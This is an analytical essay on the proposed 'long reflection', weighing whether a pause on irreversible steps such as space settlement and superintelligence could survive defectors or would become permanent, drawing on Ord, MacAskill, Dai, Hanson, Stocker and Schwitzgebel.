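# Can a long reflection survive defectors, and is it better than no pause?

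## What the long reflection is and what it would pause

The long reflection is a proposed period, lasting anywhere from centuries to a million years, in which humanity would put off irreversible choices until it better understood what is worth doing. Writers on the subject most often have in mind the choice of whether, and how, to settle other star systems. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea in Oxford around 2018 to 2020. Both belong to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, and think the very distant future deserves far more weight in present decisions than it gets.

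The proposal stems from doubt about present-day morality. Earlier societies confidently held views that now look monstrous. One of MacAskill's examples is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery. Today's societies presumably make moral errors too. Later generations could usually correct such errors, though too late for the victims. A civilisation that built its errors into something irreversible would lose that chance.

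### The three stages

Ord made the long reflection part of a larger plan in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on existential risk. He describes an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, which means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". This happens if humanity goes extinct, if civilisation collapses and never recovers, or if it survives in a terrible form that it cannot escape.

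His plan has three stages. Humanity first reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of such a catastrophe is low and stays low. It then holds the long reflection. It starts to achieve its potential only after that, through whatever large and permanent projects it has found good reason to begin.

The condition that risk "stays low" becomes much more demanding the longer the reflection lasts. If the risk of catastrophe were one in a thousand per century, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years, but only about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving a million years (0.999 to the power of 10,000). To have a 90 per cent chance of surviving the million years, it would need to reduce the risk to about one in 95,000 per century and keep it there. The same arithmetic applies to the risk that somebody breaks the pause.

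Proposed lengths for the long reflection differ by a factor of thousands. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Long reflection* collects four of them. Ord wrote in 2020 of "centuries (or more)". Hilary Greaves and her colleagues suggested perhaps tens of thousands of years in the 2019 research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford. Wei Dai, who has long written about AI safety and related philosophy, proposed thousands or millions of years in 2019. MacAskill suggested perhaps a million in a 2018 podcast interview with Lucas Perry, but in another interview that year he pictured ten billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. Nobody derived any of these numbers from an estimate of how long moral inquiry takes, and it is hard to see how anyone could. They are better read as illustrations of a delay that could be very long by historical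 standards and still short compared with the billions of years that might follow.

Critics have also objected to the order of the stages. According to a fuller version of the entry *Long reflection*, Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson argue that humanity can hardly remove nearly all existential risk without first making large, irreversible decisions about global governance, cognitive enhancement and space. The plan reserves those decisions for the second stage. If they are right, humanity has to trade safety against open options from the beginning and cannot secure safety first.

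### What would wait

Greaves and her colleagues at the Global Priorities Institute name one decision that might have to wait, "whether to attempt spreading to the stars". They raise this only as a research question, asking whether humanity is, or is likely to be, in a situation that warrants a long reflection, and how it would carry one out. In his book, Ord adds the redesign of human biology, including genetic improvement and the freedom to take on a wide variety of new bodily forms. A third example is superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

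These examples suggest a short list of things to pause, while other descriptions suggest a much broader pause. It helps to distinguish the two because people who argue about the long reflection are often arguing about different proposals.

A selective pause covers a short list of radical steps, while elections, new medicines, economic growth, scientific discovery and changes in fashion and religion continue. A broad pause covers all practically irreversible change, social as well as technical. For example, the spread of a new family structure, the death of a language, or the reorganisation of a whole economy around a new machine may be impossible to reverse in practice, even though no one decided on it.

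The two versions differ in who could defect and in what they would give up. Very few actors could launch a settlement fleet or build a superintelligence, at least while those remain hard to do, and each would need equipment that others might notice. Almost anyone could break a broad pause, including a firm with a popular product, a religious movement or a generation of teenagers, and many of them would not know they were breaking it. A broad pause would also give up most of what people expect to gain from the coming centuries, which makes having no pause look better. A verdict on one version therefore does not carry over to the other, and Hanson mostly attacks the broad one.

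The line between a selective pause and a broad one blurs. Ord's test in the book is whether someone is about to take a "bold and potentially irreversible action", one that could plausibly lock in large parts of humanity's future. Launching a fleet of starships clearly meets this test. Whether a new form of government or a very persuasive ideology meets it is a matter of judgment, and a selective pause could gradually become a broad one if the people running it apply the test loosely.

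### Ord's clarification in 2026

Six years after the book, Ord said more about the scope of the idea in reply to Dai, who had proposed renaming and partly replacing it. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) objected that the word "reflection" suggests that people have only lacked time to think. In his view, humans are too flawed to be trusted with extremely powerful technology. They have no workable moral framework, don't realise how bad they are at philosophy and long-term strategy, and are easily swayed by flattery and plausible arguments. He thought fixing these flaws would take a long process that might not succeed.

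In the comments under Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing. When Dai asked whether the long reflection was to come before or after superintelligence, Ord said he had pictured it coming before and thought MacAskill had too. He argued that humanity does not have to run the risks of getting to superintelligence, and that in a well-managed world it would instead build many narrower, safer tools like Wikipedia, theorem provers and Mathematica.

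He said the pause would apply to radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence and the spread of humanity through the galaxy. He thinks Hanson describes the proposal as a ban on everything new until someone has proved it safe or the whole reflection is over, and he called that description a "straw man". People would delay a potentially catastrophic step until they were sure that the risk was low, had found a low-risk version, or had established that the risk was unavoidable. They could then take the steps they judged worthwhile. On this account, the pause could end at different times for different technologies, for example after a century for one and after ten thousand years for another.

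Ord also wants the thinking to have no formal structure. In his reading of history, philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have together improved morality over about three thousand years with nobody in charge. He would let that process continue, and he worries that attempts to formalise it could leave humanity stuck in some trap. He would ideally give it thousands of years. He estimates in *The Precipice* that each year of waiting loses only about one part in five billion of the future, so he sets the upper bound at millions of years, when the loss would start to be appreciable.

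Ord says his views have sharpened since the book rather than changed, and on scope that seems fair. The book's test applies to single momentous actions, and nothing in it calls for a freeze on ordinary change. His description fits less well on superintelligence. Dai reread the text and found that the most plausible reading puts the reflection before superintelligence, though the text doesn't say so explicitly. MacAskill's early remarks fit Ord's recollection rather badly. In 2018 he described a reflection by people with far more technological power and vastly more intelligence than people have today, and he suggested having artificial agents do moral philosophy and offer arguments while humans kept the final judgment. He may have meant systems short of superintelligence, but that reading is a stretch.

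The two accounts differ most on structure. In the book, Ord likened the first two stages to designing a constitution for humanity. He wanted institutions that could act decisively across many countries, although he hoped to manage with the "bare minimum" of binding international constraints. The two positions are compatible if "no formal structure" describes only the thinking, and someone still enforces firm limits around it, such as stopping ships from leaving.

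Dai and Ord did not settle their disagreement about the order of the stages. Dai thinks humanity can secure itself only once self-correction is mostly done. Until then, flawed people might set the process on a bad course it cannot leave, or shared overconfidence might lead everyone to agree to stop too early. Ord granted that traps may exist during the reflection and that "first remove the traps, then reflect" is a simplification. He still thinks the order is roughly right, because he expects traps to take hold slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them.

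### Lock-in

The reason for holding back is the fear of lock-in, a term people often use loosely for anything hard to change. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) defines it in terms of uncertainty. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.) A feature of civilisation, such as its form of government, is locked in at a certain time if there is "notable uncertainty" about its final form up to that point and the uncertainty is "significantly reduced" from then on. After that time, only "a much smaller set of possibilities" still has a non-negligible probability.

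They define global value lock-in similarly. Before it, powerful actors might end up with many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much narrower range, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside it.

Under either definition, a civilisation can be locked in and still change, for example by cycling endlessly between boom and bust. Lock-in also does not have to be bad. If people reflected for ten thousand years, agreed on what matters and never changed their minds, that would be global value lock-in too. Proponents of a long reflection object to lock-in that happens before anyone has good grounds for choosing one future over another.

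MacAskill thinks this is the best definition available but still finds the term awkward, as he explains in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody could escape, but some of the cases that worry him most involve rulers who could change their society at any time and never do. Calling a society locked in whenever its present state will probably persist does not help much either, because it leaves out moments that settle a later outcome while much else keeps changing. He gives the example of whether the United States or China becomes dominant after someone builds a superintelligence that does what its makers intend. The answer could matter for the whole of the future even if either country's system of government later changed a good deal.

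He therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", by which he means effects that could easily have failed to occur, can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and change the expected value of the future. He also notes that the 2022 definition gives no sharp boundary between lock-in and other lasting effects, because "notable" and "significantly" come in degrees. This is a problem for anyone drawing up the list for a selective pause, who has to set the boundary somewhere.

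### Defectors and the four outcomes

A defector is an actor who takes a paused step while others hold back. It may be a government, a company or a small group with the necessary technology, and it need not have signed any agreement. The word suggests betrayal, which does not always fit, since some defectors would sincerely believe that waiting was the greater wrong. One defector may be enough to defeat the pause. If ninety-nine countries leave the galaxy alone and the hundredth settles it, the galaxy is still settled, and the ninety-nine have affected only who settles it.

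An attempt at a long reflection has three possible outcomes. In a completed pause, people put off irreversible steps until they are ready to choose, and then they choose. In a failed pause, a defector breaks the arrangement before people are ready. A permanent pause never ends, because the institutions that protect it or the culture that develops around it keep it going. The alternative is no pause, in which humanity takes irreversible steps as they become possible and does its moral thinking along the way.

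Humanity could complete the pause and still choose badly. This could happen without any defectors if everyone agreed to stop too early, as Dai fears, believing they were ready. A permanent pause would be a case of lock-in under the 2022 definition, since it would rule out nearly every future except the one in which people keep waiting.

Whether a long reflection can survive defectors depends on how likely the pause is to be completed, and on whether the means of preventing a failed pause would produce a permanent one. Whether it is better than no pause also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be, including what a defector would do with a galaxy that everyone else had left empty.

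## The case for attempting a long reflection

Advocates of a long reflection argue that people today are probably wrong about something morally important and would lose very little by waiting to find out. They also think that a world able to begin a long reflection would already have most of what it needs to protect it.

### Moral uncertainty

MacAskill set out the first claim in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He says Aristotle defended slavery in the belief that some people could have the good things in life only if others were slaves. The interview's introduction adds that Kant, though an early advocate of universal democracy, thought women had no place in civil society and ranked the races by moral worth. If thinkers this able could be confidently and badly wrong, people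 today should expect to be wrong about something too, and they can't expect to know what it is.

Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book, points to a possible moral error in the present. Modern industry severely harms billions of animals, and people have only very recently begun to see this as an injustice. Ord also finds grounds for hope in the past, because persecution and intolerance have clearly declined over the centuries, even if the trend is hard to see from year to year. The argument depends on both points, because waiting would gain nothing if people's moral views never improved.

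MacAskill wants people to treat moral doubt the way they treat doubt about facts. Suppose a beer is 99 per cent likely to be delicious and 1 per cent likely to be poisoned. Drinking it would be irrational, because dying is far more than a hundred times as bad as the beer is good. But people who would refuse the beer often pick a moral theory the way a fan picks a football team, and then act as if it were certainly right.

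The same reasoning applies to settling the galaxy. Suppose the people in charge are 70 per cent confident that they know which kind of civilisation is valuable, and that any other kind would be worthless. If they go ahead at once, they can expect 70 per cent of the value at stake. If more thought would raise their chance of being right to 90 per cent, thinking first would add a fifth of the total value at stake. These numbers are invented, but the example illustrates why MacAskill puts so much weight on moral information and on keeping options open. The stakes may also be higher for future people than for anyone today, because biology and scarce resources limit most of what people can now choose, as *For A Deep Reflection* points out.

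There is no agreed way to do this calculation with real moral theories, as MacAskill acknowledges. One theory might require killing one person to save five while another forbids it, and there is no obvious common scale for comparing what is at stake under each. If a theory treats lying as infinitely wrong, even a one-in-a-million chance that it is correct would seem to forbid a lie that saves a hundred lives. A long delay avoids some of these problems. MacAskill argues that more knowledge, empathy, cooperation and time look good on almost any moral view, so people who disagree about what the galaxy should be used for could still agree to aim for a world that has them. But someone who thinks humanity has a duty to fill the universe with life as soon as it can may see the delay itself as wrong, and so might defect.

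The weaker step in the argument is from past error to future correction. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that Aristotle went wrong because he hadn't thought for long enough. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, philosophers during a long reflection might defend whatever their own society depends on. MacAskill has some evidence that the method of thinking matters as well. The utilitarians Bentham and Mill argued for women's education and right to vote when common sense was against them, and Kant did much worse. However, this test judges past thinkers by today's answers, which are themselves in doubt. Stocker's objection doesn't refute the argument from past error, but it suggests that societies should keep changing and testing one another's ideas during the wait. A selective pause would allow this, while a broad one mostly would not.

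### What a delay would cost

Waiting to settle the galaxy and its neighbours reduces how much of the universe we can ever reach. The universe is expanding ever faster, so each year more distant galaxies recede too quickly for any ship or signal sent from Earth to catch them. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that radio signals from Earth will eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, about a thirtieth of the stars in the part of the universe that is observable today.

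In *The precipice*, Ord puts the loss from waiting at one part in five billion a year, which is some 400 billion stars, or roughly four galaxies the size of the Milky Way. Philosophers call losses of this kind astronomical waste. Ord thinks the relative loss is what matters, although the number of stars seems at first to be a reason to hurry. A civilisation that waits a year keeps all but a five-billionth of its potential, so the wait is worthwhile if it makes the civilisation even slightly less likely to waste the rest.

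Let *p* be the chance that humanity chooses well without waiting, *d* the amount by which waiting raises that chance, and *L* the share of the future lost by waiting. If a good choice is worth everything still within reach and a bad one is worth nothing, waiting is better when (*p* + *d*)(1 − *L*) is greater than *p*. When *L* is small, *d* has to be greater than about *p* × *L*. The table uses Ord's rate and assumes that *p* is 50 per cent.

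| Length of wait | Share of the future lost | Rise in the chance of choosing well that would repay it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 50 million | 0.000001 percentage points |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | 0.0001 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 years | 1 in 5,000 | 0.01 percentage points |
| 10,000,000 years | 1 in 500 | 0.1 percentage points |

A rise from 50 to 51 per cent would justify a wait of nearly 100 million years. Ord's remark to Dai that the losses become significant only after millions of years therefore looks cautious, if anything.

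Two changes to the assumptions leave the result much the same. First, a badly chosen future might be worse than nothing, for example if it contained suffering on a vast scale. Losing some of the reachable stars would then shrink a bad outcome as well as a good one, so delay would do even less harm. Second, we could ignore distant galaxies and assume that humanity never leaves Earth. In an interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), MacAskill says that Earth has half a billion to a billion years left. If the years of waiting counted for nothing, a wait of 10,000 years would use up at most one part in 50,000 of that time. That is a much larger fraction than in the table, but raising a 50 per cent chance of choosing well by a thousandth of a percentage point would still make up for it.

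### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation leaves out the people who live through the wait. Stocker objects that in a 10,000-year reflection, about 500 generations would be asked to give up some of their own interests for descendants more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are. He quotes Alexander Herzen, a nineteenth-century Russian radical, who asked whether people alive now should be condemned to hold up a floor for others to dance on someday.

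Ord answers, in a passage MichaelA quotes from the book, that life and progress in most areas would not stop. He suggests the Renaissance as a model, because its intellectual projects ran for centuries while people got on with everything else. This is a fair reply if the pause is selective, but even a selective pause has drawbacks. Ord's list of things to pause includes the redesign of human biology. If that covers very long lives, a great many people who might otherwise have lived on would die of old age. Stocker notes that people might be more willing to sustain the wait if they could expect to live to the end of it, but that would mean extending lives before the reflection had considered whether to do so. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises a longer-term problem. Even if nobody restricts economic growth, a ban on leaving for other stars would presumably make resources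 run short in the end.

How much the losses from waiting matter depends on the moral theory used to weigh them. With ten billion people alive at a time and lives of 80 years, about 1.25 trillion people would live during a wait of 10,000 years. If value simply adds up across everyone who will ever exist, their losses are tiny compared with what 10²¹ stars could support. If people's main duties are to those who actually exist, the wait takes something from real people to benefit people who may never be born. MacAskill says only that it is "at least plausible" that morality has an aggregative component. It would be odd to argue for a long reflection from moral uncertainty and then weigh the losses using a single contested theory.

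The calculation also assumes that waiting is safe. Even at a risk of one in a thousand per century, humanity would have a roughly 10 per cent chance of not surviving 10,000 years, which is nearly 50,000 times the loss from receding galaxies. Some of that risk would exist even without a pause. But settlements around other stars might survive a disaster on Earth, and if having them would remove even a thousandth of the risk, the safety lost by delaying them would far outweigh the lost galaxies. Ord and MacAskill both put security before reflection for this reason, since delay loses little only once humanity is secure.

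Finally, the calculation assumes that people complete the pause. Lukas Gloor, who writes about moral views that prioritize preventing suffering, made a related argument in a 2018 essay that MichaelA also excerpts. He argued that keeping options open is valuable if wise and careful people later choose among them, but that in that scenario most of the bad futures have already been avoided. He worries more about events passing a point of no return before such people are in control. A long reflection therefore has its full option value only if people complete it, and a failed pause may cause harms that the table leaves out.

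### Dai's Long Self-Correction

Dai's version of the case relies much less on time to think. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he lists eight flaws that seem hard to fix even with help from AI or enhanced intelligence. Several are about motivation. He writes that in most places morality works as a kind of status game that discourages careful strategy and philosophy. People also want power and rank, which one person can gain only at another's expense, yet almost nobody discusses this when planning for the long-term future. He also argues that people don't understand what philosophy is, so they don't know how to get better at it. And they don't see how their problems are connected, so they keep proposing partial solutions, such as making AI systems obey their makers or making sure that the right people build them first.

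As evidence of overconfidence, Dai cites FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a leading donor to effective altruism, and the early years of MIRI, a research institute that hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself. One commenter replied that FTX looks more like fraud and bad incentives than philosophical overconfidence. The same commenter thought the most important flaw was that people are bad at coordinating on a large scale, which Dai mentions only in a parenthesis and leaves off the list. That seems right for a pause, since it needs nearly everyone to hold back.

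Dai's main reason for hope is that humans have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these flaws over a very long time. If they preserve the environment in which this happened, and let nobody gain the power to derail it permanently, the progress may continue and build on itself until they can justify reshaping the universe. The weakness of this argument is that nobody knows which features of the environment produced the progress, and therefore which ones to preserve.

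Another commenter argues that machines made slavery less useful to the rich, and that television discouraged public figures from behaving badly in front of millions of people. The commenter adds that people's motives hardly changed, as their treatment of animals shows. If this is right, moral improvement has come largely from new technology, and a broad pause might stop the process it was meant to protect. A selective pause would do less harm, because most technology would continue to develop.

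Ord accepts most of Dai's diagnosis. He told Dai that he hadn't explicitly thought about many of the flaws when he wrote the book, though he isn't sure that "humans are bad at philosophy" can be made into a meaningful statement. He would also use the reflection to learn more science, so that people understand the limits of what they can achieve and the trade-offs of each path before taking it. He is more hopeful than Dai because the moral progress of the past three thousand years happened in difficult conditions, often with only a tiny number of scattered people able and free to think about moral questions.

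Ord and Dai still disagree about whether security can come before the correction. Ord compares his order of stages to putting out the current fires and building good fire defences before thinking. In Dai's view, the people in the building keep starting the fires. Ord replies that an informal process, like that of the past three thousand years, is less likely to be doomed by a mistake at the start.

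The historical record only partly supports Ord, because for nearly all of those three thousand years nobody could make a mistake that bound everyone on Earth forever. It shows that flawed people can recover from reversible errors, but it is little evidence of how they would handle irreversible ones. A third commenter proposed a target between the two positions, which is to keep errors small and slow enough for people to live through and correct them. On this view, the improvement should then follow by itself. This may be much easier than repairing human nature first, and it is close to what Ord wants, but it offers little protection against the shared overconfidence that Dai fears.

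### Why security might bring coordination

In 2020 a reader of MichaelA's collection asked how to stop people from taking irreversible steps on their own during a long reflection. The reader could think only of a totalitarian world government. MichaelA (Michael Aird) replied that this was roughly the same question as how to keep existential risk low enough for the whole period. He didn't think anyone had a detailed answer, but he said humanity may need decent answers just to avoid catastrophe and reach the reflection. So if humanity does get there, he would be more confident that it knew how to deal with such people than he is that it knows now.

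Ord's estimates of risk make this more persuasive. In an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity's chance of surviving 10,000 years would be about one in 80 million. To raise that chance to 90 per cent, humanity would have to cut the risk per century more than 150-fold. Very little of that cut could come from natural dangers, which Ord thinks can't contribute much more than one in 10,000 per century. He puts the risk from natural pandemics at one in 10,000 over the next century and the risk from engineered ones at one in 30. Most of the reduction would have to come from changing what people do, or what they are able to do to one another, so a world that had managed it would presumably have some experience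 in restraining dangerous actors.

Proponents also think the pause would require less than its critics suppose. Even the few binding constraints that Ord wants need not be absolute. In his endnotes, he suggests commitments that are very hard to overturn, like those in a constitution, or a rule that certain steps need a large supermajority. Before each irreversible step, people would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their goal, but not a complete theory of value. MacAskill adds that different groups could all gain from the arrangement, because the universe is large enough for a compromise in which some parts of civilisation pursue art and flourishing and others pursue pure bliss. A group that expects a share has less reason to grab one early, even if reflection never brings the groups to agree.

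Aird's argument is sound, but it relies on large assumptions. The world could become safe without learning to restrain anyone. Good vaccines, air filters and shelters would reduce the danger from an engineered plague even if people remained free to make one, but they wouldn't stop anyone from launching a starship. Almost nobody wants humanity to go extinct, while someone who settles the galaxy first might gain enormously, so rules that are strong enough to prevent extinction may be too weak to prevent early settlement.

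A broader definition of security closes this gap, but it makes security harder to achieve. A defector who filled the galaxy with a worthless or cruel civilisation would cause an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, so a world where such defectors remained a serious threat would not have reached existential security. On this reading, security does bring coordination, but only because Ord's first stage already includes stopping the most dangerous defectors. Stocker's example of nuclear war suggests how hard that stage could be. He thinks ending the risk might take a world government, or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Either might well be able to enforce a pause, but people would have to establish that government or monopoly before the reflection began.

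## The case that a pause would break or never end

### Choosing before reflecting

Setting up a world government to prevent nuclear war is only one of the choices that people might have to make before they could start reflecting. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker suggests that pandemics and AI with the wrong goals could require political changes just as large. Human enhancement raises the same problem. MacAskill hoped that participants would be very well informed and "perhaps intellectually augmented", but augmenting them would mean deciding before the debate whether to augment human minds, which is one of the main questions a long reflection would have to answer.

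Stocker argues that humanity could avoid extinction and still end up in a society that contains an astronomical amount of suffering, such as a galaxy run by slave-owning oligarchs. Careful reflection might reduce that danger, but only if people could first make themselves safe from extinction without making such a society more likely. He finds it hard to believe that they could. At the very least, he thinks the steps that prevent extinction would change the odds of such a society in ways nobody could predict.

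Those early choices might also bias the reflection. Stocker imagines a world that could reach the reflection only by creating and then destroying trillions of conscious AI systems. Philosophers in that world would have a strong motive to conclude that the systems had never mattered.

Much depends on whether people could later undo the changes they made to become safe. Stocker compares the situation to the Industrial Revolution, whose environmental damage may be repairable, but he doubts that human enhancement and some political reforms could be reversed. He is probably right about any enhancement that changes what people want, since the altered people may not want to change back. It is less clear that he is right about political reforms, because empires and federations have often broken up. But they usually had rivals outside their borders, and a world government would have none.

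Stocker takes his target from MacAskill, who spoke in 2018 of reducing extinction risk to "basically zero". Ord asks only that risk be low and stay low, which might require fewer drastic decisions. But even a very low yearly risk adds up, as *What is existential security* points out, so Ord's looser target helps a pause of a few centuries much more than one of a million years.

A better reply is that security and reflection can overlap. In an endnote that MichaelA quotes, Ord says some ethical questions about the long-term future may be more urgent than existential security, and that people should explore those while they are still working on security. On this view, a society considering a world government would think hard about that first and leave questions about the galaxy for later. Ord also admits a tension in his plan, because protecting humanity's potential means locking in a commitment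 to protect it. He would accept a few such constraints to prevent much worse ones.

This reply answers the objection that the plan is impossible, but people would still make some of the most important choices early, under threat, and with the least time to think.

Narrowing the pause doesn't help, because the problem arises before the pause begins. The problem is more serious if security requires a world government or altered minds, which would settle a great deal in advance, than if it requires only better vaccines and a few treaties, which would settle little.

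### Holding back for 500 generations

Stocker objects that 500 generations would have to make sacrifices for distant descendants. Those sacrifices are also a reason to doubt that the 500 generations would keep the pause going.

Defectors might have a respectable moral reason to refuse a long reflection. In *Against Longtermism* (2022), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defends caring intensely about one's children, somewhat less about their children, and only dimly about descendants a thousand generations away. He compares this to Confucian ethics, in which concern is strongest for close family and weakens with distance. His view rests on attachment to particular people and societies, not on discounting a benefit merely because it comes later, which Ord rejects. Someone who shares this view could understand the case for a long reflection and still put their grandchildren first.

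Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could hold such people back, especially since he thinks it could be rational for them to go first. Creating those institutions would be another momentous choice made before the reflection.

This objection is much stronger against a broad pause, in which everyone gives something up all the time. Under a selective pause, most people would notice little loss, just as few people today feel deprived because they may not enrich uranium. The pause would mainly restrain the few who were able and eager to take a forbidden step. But it would have to hold in every generation. If each of 500 generations had a 1 per cent chance of breaking the pause, its chance of lasting would be about one in 150. For a 90 per cent chance of lasting, the risk per generation would have to be below about one in 4,700.

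Stocker thinks the best reply is that the reflection might be short. He cites an estimate that all humans who have ever lived have performed about 10³⁶ mental computations in total. A computer the size of a planet could perform 10⁴² operations a second, so it could in principle repeat all that thinking in a millionth of a second. If computation can answer moral questions, the reflection might take days.

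He doubts that this saves the proposal, for two reasons. People would still have to build the computer, and they could make disastrous choices while building it. And a reflection that lasted a few days would no longer be the long middle stage of Ord's plan. In one of the 2018 interviews that MichaelA collects, MacAskill also objected that it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to tell obedient AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

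A more modest version of the reply is still useful. If narrower tools shortened the wait from 10,000 years to 100, only about five generations would have to hold back. If each had the same 1 per cent risk of breaking the pause, it would have a 95 per cent chance of lasting.

### Small choices that add up

Hanson's 2021 criticism starts from how societies normally change. People make many small choices that are correlated because they respond to the same prices, fashions and expectations. Within a few decades, these choices can add up to a change that would be extremely hard to reverse, even if reversing it remained possible in principle.

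Each household that bought a private car, for example, did so for its own reasons. Employers, shops and builders then adapted to people who could drive, which gave more households a reason to buy a car. No one decided to rebuild cities around cars, but undoing that now would mean moving homes, workplaces and roads.

Hanson argues that changes like this are common, and that preventing them for centuries would take far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic. The authorities would have to watch ordinary life everywhere, since an irreversible trend might start in any part of it. He thinks such a system would amount to a world government. Ord's book warns against a world with a single point of control, partly because it might lock in bad values.

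Ord replies that Hanson attacks a ban nobody has proposed. Haydn Belfield's *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’* (March 2021), which predates Hanson's criticism, gives this some support. It describes proponents as wanting to hold off on specific steps such as transhumanist enhancement. But proponents have sometimes used language that fits Hanson's reading. MacAskill described tens of thousands of years in which people would not really try to build civilisation in any particular way, and would work on the question of value instead. In his book, Ord considers "minimising lock-in" as a guiding principle, which, taken literally, would cover the car as well as the starship.

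The two sides are closer than the phrase "straw man" suggests. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few limited areas, for limited times, to think about especially important actions, which is nearly a selective pause. Their main remaining disagreement is about length, since thousands of years is hardly a limited time.

Limiting a broad pause to changes that are irreversible even in principle would exempt the car, but also almost everything else. With unlimited money and cooperation, people could undo nearly any change short of extinction. Any useful rule has to depend on how hard a change would be to reverse, which brings back Hanson's problem of where to draw the line.

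His argument seems close to decisive against a broad pause. A selective pause avoids most of it, though people could still reach a forbidden step through a series of small ones. A company might mine asteroids, its workers might settle near the mines, and their descendants might move outward for several centuries until the nearest star was only a somewhat longer trip. Each move would look like ordinary growth. A regulator would have to stop one of them, and the people affected could reasonably say that it differed little from the one before.

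A selective pause would also let people's values drift. Ord wants them to keep changing, because he credits this untidy process with past moral progress. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* worried enough about drift to suggest tying the future to the values of 2026, then noted that earlier civilisations could have used the same rule to preserve wives' obedience to their husbands. It is hard to see how anyone could prevent the bad changes in advance without also preventing the good ones.

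### Why people might never end it

Hanson expects that if a broad pause did hold, people would grow up in a static world devoted to discussing values, and many would come to see that world as proper, even ideal. They would then judge proposals to end it by standards they had learned inside it. Stocker similarly asks why people who could spend 10,000 years on a shared philosophical project would want to stop.

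History makes this prediction fairly plausible. For most of the human past, technology and ways of life changed very slowly by modern standards, so people can evidently live in a nearly static society. This supports the claim that people could get used to a long pause, though it also weakens the claim that such a pause is contrary to human nature.

The rule for ending the pause could make matters worse. Hanson points out that if ending it requires a strong consensus, any small group may be able to veto the end. Suppose 20 blocs must all agree, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of being ready. The chance of unanimous agreement is only about 12 per cent. If only 14 must agree, the chance is more than 99 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real blocs would influence one another, but the example illustrates how much the voting rule matters.

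A low threshold is also dangerous because it makes it easier for an overconfident majority to end the reflection too early, which is what Dai fears. In a 2020 interview excerpt posted under MichaelA's collection, Ord said that the consensus should be one people would still accept in a thousand years, and that present political debate falls well short of this. This high standard is sensible for a permanent choice, but a group that preferred to keep waiting could always claim that nobody had met it.

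Hanson's point about a static culture has much less force against a selective pause, because science, politics and everyday life would keep changing. People could also lift the restrictions one at a time, but attitudes to a single forbidden step might still harden. After 5,000 years, a ban on interstellar travel could have become a religious taboo, and the organisation that enforced it would have its own staff, budget and reasons to continue.

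The veto problem applies to each restriction separately, and one permanent restriction could cause most of the harm of a pause that never ends. Ord thinks much of humanity's potential lies beyond the solar system. A civilisation that never lifted the ban on space settlement would lose most of that potential, even if it flourished in every other way.

### Selection for short-term interest

Schwitzgebel criticizes Ord's hope for lasting existential security, which the long reflection depends on. He expects danger to grow as technology improves, because more people, including some outside governments, will be able to do enormous harm by accident or on purpose. He says that to expect the risk to fall and stay low, we would need a powerful argument that human inclinations or abilities will permanently change.

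Greater cooperation might be such a change, but he thinks selection would work against it. As long as some groups leave more descendants than others, those that let others make the sacrifices will have an advantage. A selfish group might profit from a technology with a one in 1,000 chance per year of destroying humanity, and could do well for centuries before the disaster happened. To suppress the group, the cautious majority might need "warlike force", with all the risks of war, or a contest of deception that it could lose.

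Even a small advantage in population growth matters over a long pause. Suppose that 1 per cent of people belong to a group that ignores long-term risks, and that the ratio of its numbers to everyone else's grows by 1 per cent each generation. After 500 generations the group would make up about 59 per cent of the population. This assumes that children keep their parents' outlook, which they often don't, and that the advantage never disappears.

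Selection threatens a selective pause less directly. Impatience to settle other stars doesn't bring anyone more descendants until somebody leaves, and by then the pause has failed. Selection could still favour groups that grow quickly and want more resources, and these groups might eventually press to leave.

Ord had already given a partial answer in 2020, when he told Wiblin and colleagues why he expected humanity to become more careful. Concern for animals and the environment was not part of common-sense morality for most of history, but it spread widely within a generation, and he hopes concern for humanity's survival will do the same. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, replied that factory farming and climate change were both getting worse despite the new concern, and that the share of vegetarians had stayed "oddly flat". Ord conceded that his examples make only half the case. They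 show that people can adopt a new moral concern quickly, but not whether it will overcome strong incentives.

A norm that 99 per cent of people accept may do a great deal of good in farming or pollution, because each person who complies reduces the harm. It does much less for a pause when the remaining 1 per cent can settle the galaxy on their own.

Schwitzgebel guesses that most future generations with advanced technology will face an existential risk of perhaps 1 per cent per century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a 1,000-year reflection, a 37 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years, and almost no chance of surviving a million. His argument therefore counts much more against the longest proposals than against Ord's "centuries (or more)".

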